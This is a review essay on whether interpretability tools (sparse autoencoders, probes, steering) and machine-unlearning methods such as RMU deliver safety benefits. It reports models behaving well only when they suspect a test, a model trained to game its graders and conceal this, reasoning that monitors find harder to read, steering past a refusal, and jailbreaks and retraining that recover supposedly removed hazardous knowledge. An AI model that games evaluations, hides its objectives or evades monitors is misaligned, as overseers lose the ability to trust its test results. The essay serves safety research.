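### The promise in *Scaling Monosemanticity*

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's main models. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs. When the team fixed that feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described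 itself as the bridge.

Other features concerned deception, sycophancy, bias, security flaws in code and biological weapons. Increasing the activation of a feature for scam emails made the model write a scam email, which it normally refused to do. The team hoped such features might eventually let people reliably tell whether a model was lying, or detect and stop help with biological weapons.

The experiments measured how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations, how well the names fitted the passages, and whether changing a feature changed the output. The last of these is causal evidence. But the team did not report two figures that a lie detector would need: how often the deception features were active when a model deceived someone, and how often they were active when it was only reading a spy novel.

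Templeton and colleagues called their work on safety preliminary, and pointed out that a model can understand what a lie is, and be able to tell one, without deceiving anyone in practice. They also showed that their dictionary of features was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Such gaps matter for enumerative safety, a proposal to list everything a model represents and check that nothing on the list is dangerous. Because an SAE can miss things the model represents, the lack of a feature for some kind of treachery is weak evidence that the model can't represent it. The team expected that finding all the features with the same method would take more computing power than training the model had.

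The paper therefore made the moderate claim that the method could help, and it included suitable warnings. Others made bolder claims. A 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a "tantalizing possibility" of understanding the inner workings of AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful, and set 2027 as the target for interpretability that could reliably detect most problems in a model.

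### Tests against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also invested heavily in SAEs. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalled that the team spent the first half of 2024 improving reconstruction scores without learning much about whether the technique was useful. The team then switched to tasks with a clear measure of success.

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result. It tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, including prompts of a different kind from those in the training data. There was good reason to expect that they would, because an ordinary linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones that disappear in new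 data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features should have fewer accidental patterns to use.

The ordinary probe did best and was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the new kinds. The team then trained SAEs on conversations, in case the original ones had been trained on the wrong sort of text, but this closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations also did worse on the new prompts, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some of the information the probe needed.

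A broader study reached a similar result, so the finding is less likely to be a fluke of one task on one small model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on 113 datasets, under conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as scarce data or wrong labels. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement, because nobody could tell in advance which datasets those would be.

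For steering, the main test is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on two Gemma models. It uses 500 concepts from the published descriptions of SAE features, so each concept has a feature that is supposed to match it. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on each of three qualities: containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89 on average, while steering with SAE features scored about 0.17.

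*AxBench* also tested concept detection. SAE features had an average AUROC of about 0.70, while a detector based on the difference between average activations on passages with and without the concept scored about 0.94. Using labelled examples to choose the best SAE feature for each concept raised the SAE score to about 0.92, so much of the original gap came from misleading feature names rather than a lack of suitable features. This correction does not restore the main advantage claimed for SAEs, since someone with labelled examples could train a probe instead.

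Better selection also helps with steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* that a feature which responds to a concept in the text often does little to produce it in the output. Discarding features with little effect on the output improved SAE steering by a factor of two to three and made it competitive with methods trained on labelled data. *AxBench* was therefore a fair test of SAEs as people were using them in early 2025, but its result underestimates how well they can steer.

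How SAE steering compares with prompting also depends on the task. In a commercial case study called *Sieve*, engineers wanted to stop a model from using regular expressions (a compact notation for searching text) in the code it wrote. The prompts often exceeded 10,000 tokens, and at that length even strong models ignored the instruction. Steering with SAE features worked better and had almost no effect on unrelated prompts. This is one of the few practical tasks on which SAEs have beaten well-chosen baselines, but it had nothing to do with safety.

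After its negative result, the DeepMind team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept them as a tool. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's December 2025 statement, describes a broader shift from reverse-engineering models to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. Nanda's summary of the SAE results is more favourable than the 2025 report's title. He describes SAEs as "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations nobody expected, but says they performed worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already had a concept in mind. For example, Smith and colleagues had found SAEs fairly helpful for noticing flaws in datasets, although Kantamneni and colleagues achieved similar results without them.

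Researchers may not need a trained dictionary for some of these jobs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a model's individual neurons, which require no extra training and which companion work found easier to interpret than earlier researchers had assumed. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in models. The post's summary reports both these successes and the weaker performance against trained classifiers.

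### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A weaker test than usefulness is whether an interpretability method can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They then scored the features with a standard automated test, in which one language model describes a feature from passages that activate it and another uses the description to predict which other passages will. Features from the random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

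A random network still receives real text, and the same word produces similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues also found that features of trained networks were more abstract and less tied to particular words, a difference the standard score does not capture. SAEs can therefore reveal something a model has learned. Papers had used high average interpretability scores as evidence of quality, but such scores do not establish that the SAEs have done this.

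*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that the problem is general. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software reported that parts of its brain responded. The software tested many small regions, and at a 5% threshold about one test in 20 comes out positive by chance.

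The team produced a similar artefact with BERT, an older language model, after randomizing all its weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. Many correlations passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, as the team says. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because the words themselves carry sentiment and random processing preserves some of it. The probe therefore detected real information about sentiment that the network never learned.

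The remedy for this is to run the same analysis on randomized copies of the network. If *B* copies are tested and *k* of them score at least as high as the trained network, then

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*B* + 1).

If none of 20 randomized copies scores as high as the trained model, *p* is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Suppose a probe for deception is right 85% of the time on a trained model and about 80% of the time on its randomized copies. The probe does much better than guessing, but most of its accuracy comes from the wording of the test, and only five points come from anything the model learned. When Méloux and colleagues applied this kind of test to probing, some findings disappeared and others shrank substantially. The test can take little compute, since shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations at one layer doesn't require retraining the model.

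Randomized copies do not solve what the paper regards as the deeper problem, that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well. In statistical terms, the explanation is not identifiable. Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation *e* as a simplified model that should answer questions *q* about the network, such as what it would output if someone changed a certain activation. Its error is

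*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(true answer to *q*, answer from *e*)],

where *D* measures how far apart two answers are and E is the average over the questions chosen. The explanation is identifiable only if a single *e* has the lowest error, apart from differences that do not matter. Take a network with two pathways, either of which is enough to produce a behaviour. Disabling one changes nothing, and so does disabling the other. A researcher who asks only whether each pathway is sufficient can explain the behaviour perfectly well with either. Asking what happens when both are disabled would expose the redundancy.

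For a safety monitor, the missed pathway could be the one that matters. But most of the evidence for the general argument comes from other people's studies, and some comes from toy models, so it doesn't show how often redundant pathways would defeat a real monitor. Méloux and colleagues also exempt exploratory work that generates hypotheses, which is where Nanda found SAEs most useful. A hypothesis drawn from an SAE can therefore be valuable without being an established explanation, if someone then tests it another way.

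One reply is that whether a tool works matters more than whether it explains anything. Méloux and colleagues share this view but point out that a benchmark of usefulness can also mislead without a control. They are right, though which control is needed depends on the claim. For example, a company that wants to block harmful prompts needs to know whether the probe beats a simple text classifier on new prompts. It doesn't need to know what the probe detects, at least until the kinds of prompts it receives change.

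### Safety uses that researchers have tested

One of the clearest tests of a safety use involved evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its good scores are weak evidence of how it will behave with real users. Nanda recalls that in Anthropic's tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, but it was also much better than its predecessors at noticing that it was being tested.

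Anthropic's researchers looked for a way to remove the suspicion. The basic method that Nanda describes needs only two sets of prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user:

**v** = average activations (test) − average activations (real use).

As expected, subtracting a multiple of **v** from the activations while the model worked made it act less as if it were in a test. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, misaligned behaviour then became more common in some of the tests. The model's perfect score was therefore partly a result of its acting as if it were in a test.

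This experiment tested the use the researchers had named, on the model they were about to release, and the result changed how much trust the evaluations deserved. It does not prove that the steered model believed it was dealing with real users, since the model may represent suspicion in ways that steering with **v** does not change. Nanda concluded that the field's efforts to understand networks almost completely had contributed next to nothing, while subtracting one set of numbers from another had worked. That slightly understates the value of SAEs, because Anthropic's audit also used SAE features to identify which internal representations had changed during training, and some of those concerned fake or suspicious content.

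SAEs have also helped in blind tests with a planted problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed its automated graders would reward, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, using SAEs among other methods. These three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The exercise shows that auditors with such access can uncover a hidden objective, but it does not show how much SAEs contributed, because searching the training data was also very effective.

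A later method reduces that ambiguity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dictionary of features with ordinary sentences. Two copies of the language model are trained together, one to describe an activation and the other to rebuild it from the description as closely as possible. The researchers then gave the tool to AI agents investigating the model from the auditing exercise. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without the training data.

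Anthropic also used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. As with SAEs, the training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. Readers can more easily accept a fluent sentence about what a model "believes" than a list of numbers, which makes the sentence more dangerous when it is wrong. The team therefore checked its findings with independent methods.

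Probes have come furthest as a working safeguard. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs that worked on short prompts failed on long ones. A probe typically gives each token a score and averages the scores, so a harmful request of 50 tokens in a document of 50,000 has a thousandth of the weight in the average. The team replaced the average with a maximum, so harmless text no longer diluted the signal. This fixed the problem with long prompts, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as multi-turn conversations.

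The tests included standard jailbreaks and attackers who adapted to the probe. The team also compared the probes with language models prompted to do the same job, and found that combining the two gave the best accuracy for the compute used. A probe can screen everything with little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway, and pass uncertain cases to a slower model that uses more compute. Google then used probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini. The evidence covers almost every step between a test score and a safety benefit, including a decision to deploy based on the results. It doesn't include a measurement of how many cyberattacks the probes prevented, which would be hard to obtain for any safeguard.

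Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team, which had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, now concentrates on research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has worked well. Tools of that kind are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

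Such monitors are needed more than they were in 2024, because reading a model's written reasoning may be becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic has also used interpretability to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems. Investigators of such incidents often need to know how the model interpreted its situation when it acted, and its outputs alone may not show this.

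### A sceptic's case, revisited

Before most of these tests existed, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argued mainly that for almost any practical goal, there is probably a better method than interpretability. For example, researchers can predict what future systems will do by measuring behaviour. They tested models and found that the models suddenly acquire certain abilities during training, then looked for the mechanism.

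Segerie was especially doubtful about detecting deception. Explaining one circuit in a small model does not help unless researchers can find the circuits that matter, and they can't rule out deception without examining everything. Even a complete search might fail, because a model that later deceives people may not be planning to when researchers inspect it. Segerie borrowed an analogy from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, in which a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for being in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but still take the chance when it comes.

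In a later review, Segerie went through the post claim by claim and gave each a rough probability of having been right.

| Claim in 2023 | Segerie's later probability that it was right |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is a poor guide to future systems. | Over 90% |
| It can give people a false sense of control. | 70–90% |
| Other methods will probably do better for any practical goal. | 30–70% |
| Auditing deception with interpretability is out of reach. | 30–70% |
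| Success would be harmful because it would also make AI more capable. | 10–30% |

The success of SAEs surprised Segerie, who knew people who had tried the idea and failed. But Segerie still saw no way to use SAEs to show that a model is safe. A model may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. An SAE trained on text without that phrase will probably contain no feature for the behaviour. The review also repeats a report by the researcher Stephen Casper that a policy memo had dismissed AI safety concerns on the grounds that mechanistic interpretability was solved. Templeton and colleagues had not claimed this, and their caveats were evidently less widely known than their result.

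Later evidence supports Segerie's central claim for one kind of interpretability but not for another. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt distinguished the two in a reply to the post. Greenblatt thought that explaining a model from its smallest parts upwards would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful, while tools that look for a high-level property, such as probes, could help much sooner. As a standard for the ambitious approach, Greenblatt suggested that an explanation should let someone build a system as good as one trained with 90% of the original computing power. In 2024 OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through an SAE with 16 million features, and the result performed like a model trained with about 10%. Segerie's doubts about the ambitious approach have therefore held up well, but the doubts about probes and steering have not. The Gemini probes proved useful alongside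 a language model that reads the text, and steering revealed a flaw in the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the test scores had not shown.

Rohin Shah, who works on safety at DeepMind, wrote in another reply that applying interpretability to a practical task "keeps you honest", because people who have misunderstood a model will fail at the task. The SAE tests support his point, whether or not all research must be judged that way.

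The field's own reviews remain cautious. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025) lists monitoring and auditing AI systems for unsafe thinking among the applications that still need work. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) organize their long survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, around the question "Does understanding how models work actually make them safer?" They note that safety motivates many interpretability studies, but consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of relying on interpretability. Their caution is fair for the ambitious uses but would be too harsh for detecting misuse with probes, where the tests are good and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about determined attackers and effects outside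 the laboratory.

| Claimed or hoped-for use | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features could reveal when a model is lying. | Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet and changed the model's behaviour by altering features. | The features affect behaviour. The experiments did not measure accuracy as a lie detector. |
| Listing all of a model's features could show that it is safe. | The same team checked whether an SAE had a feature for every London borough. | About 60% had one, so a missing feature does not show that the model lacks the concept. |
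| SAE features can detect harmful requests, including new kinds. | DeepMind compared them with an ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B. | The ordinary probe won. SAEs trained on conversations closed about half the gap. |
| SAE features can control a model's behaviour. | *AxBench* compared them with prompting and other methods on 500 concepts. | Prompting scored about 0.89 and SAEs about 0.17. Better selection of features later improved SAE steering two- to threefold. |
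| Features that are easy to describe show what a model has learned. | Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on random networks. | Standard scores were similar for random and trained networks, but trained networks had more abstract features. |
| Interpretability can help auditors find a hidden objective. | Four teams investigated a model with a planted objective. AI agents later repeated the task with descriptions of its activations. | Three teams succeeded, with help from training data. The agents beat those with other tools and could succeed without the data. |
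| Suppressing evaluation awareness makes safety tests more informative. | Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 during its tests before release. | Misaligned behaviour rose in some tests, so the original scores had been too favourable. |
| Probes can catch misuse in a public product. | Google tested probes for cyberattack requests on long prompts, jailbreaks and adaptive attacks. | Google put probes into Gemini after changes to their design and training data. Their effect on actual attacks is unknown. |
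| Monitors that read activations can catch problems that a model's written reasoning does not reveal. | Anthropic runs such monitors in production. | Anthropic finds them useful, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. |

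## Do unlearning papers show that dangerous knowledge is gone?

Usually they don't. Most papers on machine unlearning show that a model answers fewer questions correctly about a dangerous subject, which can happen because the model has lost the knowledge or because it has stopped using it. Later tests of the best-known methods suggest that most of the knowledge was still there. Hiding knowledge can still prevent some misuse, but to show that, a paper has to measure how much effort a particular kind of attacker needs to get the knowledge back.

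### The strict definition

Interest in unlearning grew out of privacy law. When someone asks a company to delete their data, the company may also have to remove the data's effect on its models, preferably without retraining them. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, set out the strict definition that researchers developed for this purpose. An unlearning method takes a model trained on a dataset *D* and changes it to forget part of that data, *F*. The method succeeds if and only if the changed model is statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on *D* without *F*.

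The comparison has to be statistical because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Exact success is rarely possible for large models, and researchers often settle for an approximate version with two tolerances, ε and δ. If *U* is the unlearned model and *R* the retrained one, then for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*U* ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε Pr[*R* ∈ *S*] + δ, and

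Pr[*R* ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε Pr[*U* ∈ *S*] + δ.

*S* can stand for any property a model might have, such as giving the right year for the founding of the World Health Organization. If a retrained model has a 25% chance of giving the right year, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, then the unlearned model's chance must be between about 21.7% and 28.6%. The same ε and δ apply to every property, so when both are small, no test can reliably tell the two kinds of model apart. Setting both to zero gives the exact definition.

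An unlearned model may meet this standard and still be able to state a dangerous fact, if the fact also appears in the data that wasn't removed. A model that refuses every question about a subject may fail the standard, because a retrained model would still give answers, and some would be right by chance.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by fact instead of by document. The WHO was founded in 1948. Imagine a world where the answer was 1949 and the training data said so. If unlearning has truly removed the fact, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. In symbols,

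*I*(*U*; *Y*) = 0,

where *Y* is the correct answer, *U* is now the set of weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is closer to what people want for weapons knowledge, because it doesn't matter which document taught the model something dangerous. It only makes sense for facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge, though, and much of what an attacker would want to know is not like that.

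### WMDP and RMU: the promise

Safety papers seldom test a model against either definition. The most influential set of questions they use instead comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). In it, Li, Pan and colleagues argue for unlearning on the grounds that jailbreaks can get past a model's refusals but gain the attacker nothing if the model doesn't have the knowledge.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so experts wrote questions about closely related knowledge. The team then checked the proxy against 122 biosecurity questions it had withheld as too sensitive. A model's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. That is good evidence that the public questions can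 stand in for more dangerous ones, but it doesn't show that either set predicts who could build a weapon. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may be unable to put its knowledge together.

Their unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), gives the model some further training with two aims. On hazardous text, it pushes the activations at one layer towards a large, fixed, random pattern, which later layers cannot process. On ordinary text from Wikipedia, it keeps the activations close to what they were. The loss is

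*L* = *L*(forget) + α*L*(retain),

where *L*(forget) is the average of ‖**a**′ − *c***u**‖² over hazardous text and *L*(retain) is the average of ‖**a**′ − **a**‖² over ordinary text. Here **a** and **a**′ are the activations before and after the change, **u** is the random direction, *c* sets its size and α sets the balance between the two aims. Nothing in this loss requires the model to lose a fact. The loss is low whenever hazardous text produces noise at the chosen layer and ordinary text does not.

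The results on WMDP were much better than those of the three earlier unlearning methods that the team tried. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Biosecurity, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | General knowledge, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

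RMU removed between 82% and 89% of the accuracy above guessing on the biosecurity questions. It also reduced other knowledge more than the last column shows. Zephyr's score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on ordinary virology questions and from 65.0% to 45.0% on computer security. Li and colleagues report both drops and say that the method unlearns too much.

#### The paper's own tests of robustness

Li and colleagues went beyond test scores in three ways. They trained probes to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated jailbreak on Yi-34B with one prompt from each of two domains. The jailbreak worked on the original model within 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. In an appendix, they trained an unlearned model further on hazardous cybersecurity text, and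 its score recovered.

Based on the first two results, the team writes in the introduction that it has demonstrated that RMU is robust. Two prompts are very little evidence for that, and elsewhere in the paper the team calls the same experiment qualitative and its result "a signal". The probes are also weak evidence, because a simple probe can only find information that is encoded in the activations in a simple form, and RMU is designed to scramble the activations.

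The further training in the appendix used the kind of text that the model was supposed to forget, so the result does not show whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned it afresh. Either way, someone who can download a model can undo the protection. According to a caption in the appendix, RMU "does not mitigate risks from open-source models". Yet the discussion section begins with the claim that unlearning on WMDP mitigates risk for both closed and open models, then limits the claim for open models to people who use them without modifying them.

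Most of the paper's claims are limited to one threat model, in which a company keeps the weights private and attackers see only the model's outputs. The abstract says only that unlearning "may be a concrete path" to less misuse. Li and colleagues also warn that RMU may obfuscate knowledge more than it unlearns it, and that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety. The opening of the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, omits these cautions and says that the first version of the method "removes hazardous knowledge". In their answers to Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire on how research reduces existential risk, Li and colleagues state without qualification that WMDP makes it harder for malicious people to cause a catastrophe, although none of the paper's experiments had people attempt any task.

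### Removed or hidden?

Deeb and Roger designed a test that can distinguish hidden knowledge from relearned knowledge. They collected facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and had a model unlearn all of them. They then gave a simulated attacker most of the facts and checked whether the attacker could recover the rest. If the model had lost that knowledge, the attacker's facts should not help recover it.

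They ran the test on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with RMU and two other methods. The result is a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack / accuracy of the original model after the same attack.

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that the model did poorly on everything else, most of the accuracy on historical dates came back. Deeb and Roger also tested an RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, and most of its lost accuracy returned too.

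The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scores 65% on four-choice questions, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 57%, which keeps 80% of the original model's accuracy above guessing. Each test also used only 157 questions, run twice, so individual scores could be off by five or six percentage points. Neither problem changes the conclusion that these methods hid most of the knowledge they appeared to remove.

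Unlearning did better in one part of the experiment, where Deeb and Roger trained the model on random birthdays for invented people and then had it unlearn them. Recovery rates for two of the three methods fell below 35%, not far from chance, while RMU's stayed high. So some methods may really remove facts that a model learned in a short burst of extra training, which would help anyone who wants to delete recently added data. But many unlearning papers test their methods on facts added in just this way, so their results may make the methods look more reliable than they would be on knowledge from the original training. Deeb and Roger note that their finding comes from a single dataset.

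The test can show that a model still has the facts, but it can't show that they are gone, because a better attack might recover them. It also covers only facts, not skills, because nobody can split an ability such as writing code into independent pieces and give an attacker half of them.

### When a test puts knowledge back

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that the tests which discredited unlearning are themselves flawed, partly because a test can teach the model what it is supposed to detect. They showed this with TOFU, a popular benchmark whose questions cover 200 invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on questions about some of these authors. It then did better on questions about the others, whom it could not have known about. It had presumably picked up patterns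 in how the questions were written. An evaluator who saw this improvement in an unlearned model would have concluded that the model still remembered the authors.

Deeb and Roger anticipated the problem. They gave their test to a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, which scored only 31.2%, so the test taught it very little. They could not run the same check on real historical dates, because they would have needed a similar model that had never read about them. Their main result is therefore a little less secure than the one about birthdays.

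Feng and colleagues raise the same objection to attacks that use a specially chosen prompt. In one earlier study, a 100-token prompt raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a prompt can carry about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Specifying the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The prompt is therefore long enough to contain the answers, but this doesn't show that it does. The researchers who made it used fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could contain the answers to the others.

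Another experiment by Feng and colleagues is more persuasive but still ambiguous. Using a model that had memorized the test, they produced a prompt that raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have contained information about the answers, or it may have helped the ordinary model use knowledge it already had.

Their most important finding is that the measured success of an attack depends on the answer format. Under the same kind of attack, an unlearned model picked the right letter for 53.9% of the biosecurity questions but answered only 26.3% correctly when it had to write its answer out. An attacker needs the written answer, so multiple-choice tests can exaggerate how much useful knowledge an attack recovers. The same doubt applies to the original claims of success, because Li and colleagues also scored their models by the letter each model picked. When Feng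 and colleagues compared RMU with another method in three answer formats, which method ranked higher depended on the format.

Feng and colleagues' criticism does not show that RMU removed the knowledge. They cite a study in which an RMU model's score on the biosecurity questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to its 64.4% before unlearning, after a tiny amount of further training on text from outside the material it was meant to forget. So little text could hardly have contained the answers to more than a thousand questions. It is still unclear how much of the recovered knowledge a person could use. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and report how much information a test could add, and check several answer formats.

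### What the benchmarks reward

Unlearning benchmarks can also mislead when nobody attacks the model. In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used the same basic design, with one set of questions about what the model should forget and another about what it should keep. WMDP and TOFU alone appeared in 31% of the papers. Several papers used only WMDP, although its creators had warned against doing so.

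With this design, a method can score well by telling the two sets of questions apart. Thaker and colleagues took harmless exam questions and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text RMU is trained to scramble. The right answer was still there, and the original model did slightly better than before. The RMU model's accuracy fell by about 28 points, to little more than guessing, and a later version of RMU, designed to be more robust, did even worse. The RMU model seems to react to an alarming word, which fits the way RMU works.

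In one test on TOFU, the same prompt contained a question about a forgotten author and a question about a remembered one. One method refused both questions and another answered both. A filter that searches for the forgotten authors' names, and refuses if it finds one, gets a nearly perfect score without changing the model.

They built a similar filter for WMDP, a classifier that spots hazardous questions before the model answers. On biosecurity it did about as well as RMU (31.7% against 31.2%), and it preserved far more ordinary virology knowledge (49.4% against 25.9%). It was much worse on cybersecurity (39.8% against 28.2%), and it had the advantage of training on half of the benchmark's questions. Still, a filter is the obvious baseline when attackers can see only a model's outputs, and Li and colleagues had compared RMU only with other unlearning methods. Li and colleagues argued that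 unlearning was preferable because a jailbroken model would have nothing to reveal, but that isn't true if the knowledge is still in the weights.

### Is "unlearning" the wrong word?

Yoon, Jun and No think that much of this confusion comes from the name. They want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the strict definition and use words such as suppression, editing, obfuscation or refusal for the rest. They class RMU as obfuscation and say WMDP measures suppressed capability. They also say the leading benchmarks differ in how closely they follow the strict definition.

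| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Does it compare with a retrained model? |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | Yes, but several later papers leave the comparison out. |
| MUSE | Specified training texts | For privacy leaks, yes. For remembered text and knowledge, it treats less overlap with the original as better. |
| RWKU | Real people | No. |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | No. |

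Their best argument is that a model can keep the skills it gained from data it was meant to unlearn. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical solutions taken from another company's model without permission, and must later make the model unlearn them. If the model refuses to repeat the solutions, it will pass the usual tests, even if it has kept all the mathematical ability it gained from them. A model retrained without the solutions would lack that ability. This also matters for safety, because a model could refuse every question in a hazardous dataset and still be better at biology from training on it.

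One could reply that safety does not require unlearning in this sense. If the danger is that a user will obtain certain instructions, a system that reliably withholds them prevents that, whatever remains in the weights. Yoon, Jun and No accept this and call non-disclosure "a valuable and often sufficient objective". They would also accept labels such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" if each had its own standard of evidence. Deeb and Roger also concede that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach.

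The reply is right, and the strict definition is a poor target for weapons knowledge anyway, since it lets a model keep any fact that also appears elsewhere in its training data. But a paper that claims suppression has to specify which attackers the claim covers, and Thaker and colleagues note that most unlearning papers don't. For users who can only send prompts, RMU might be a useful extra layer, especially if the company gives approved researchers the full model, as Li and colleagues suggest. The evidence for this is mixed, however. Deeb and Roger cite a later study, by some of the researchers who developed RMU, in which people broke it with hand-written jailbreaks although it had resisted many automated ones. Suppression should therefore be tested against attackers who know the defence and adapt to it. For people who can download the weights and retrain the model, the appendix to Li and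 colleagues' paper shows that RMU doesn't prevent them from recovering the knowledge.

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that even if unlearning truly removed dangerous information, a capable model could work it out again from the harmless knowledge it keeps. Removing the harmless knowledge as well would hurt the doctors and security engineers who rely on it. They conclude that privacy is the most viable use of unlearning, because the target there is a specific piece of data rather than an ability. The paper is a review and doesn't measure how easily current models can rebuild removed knowledge, so that remains an open question. The answer will probably change as models get better at reasoning.

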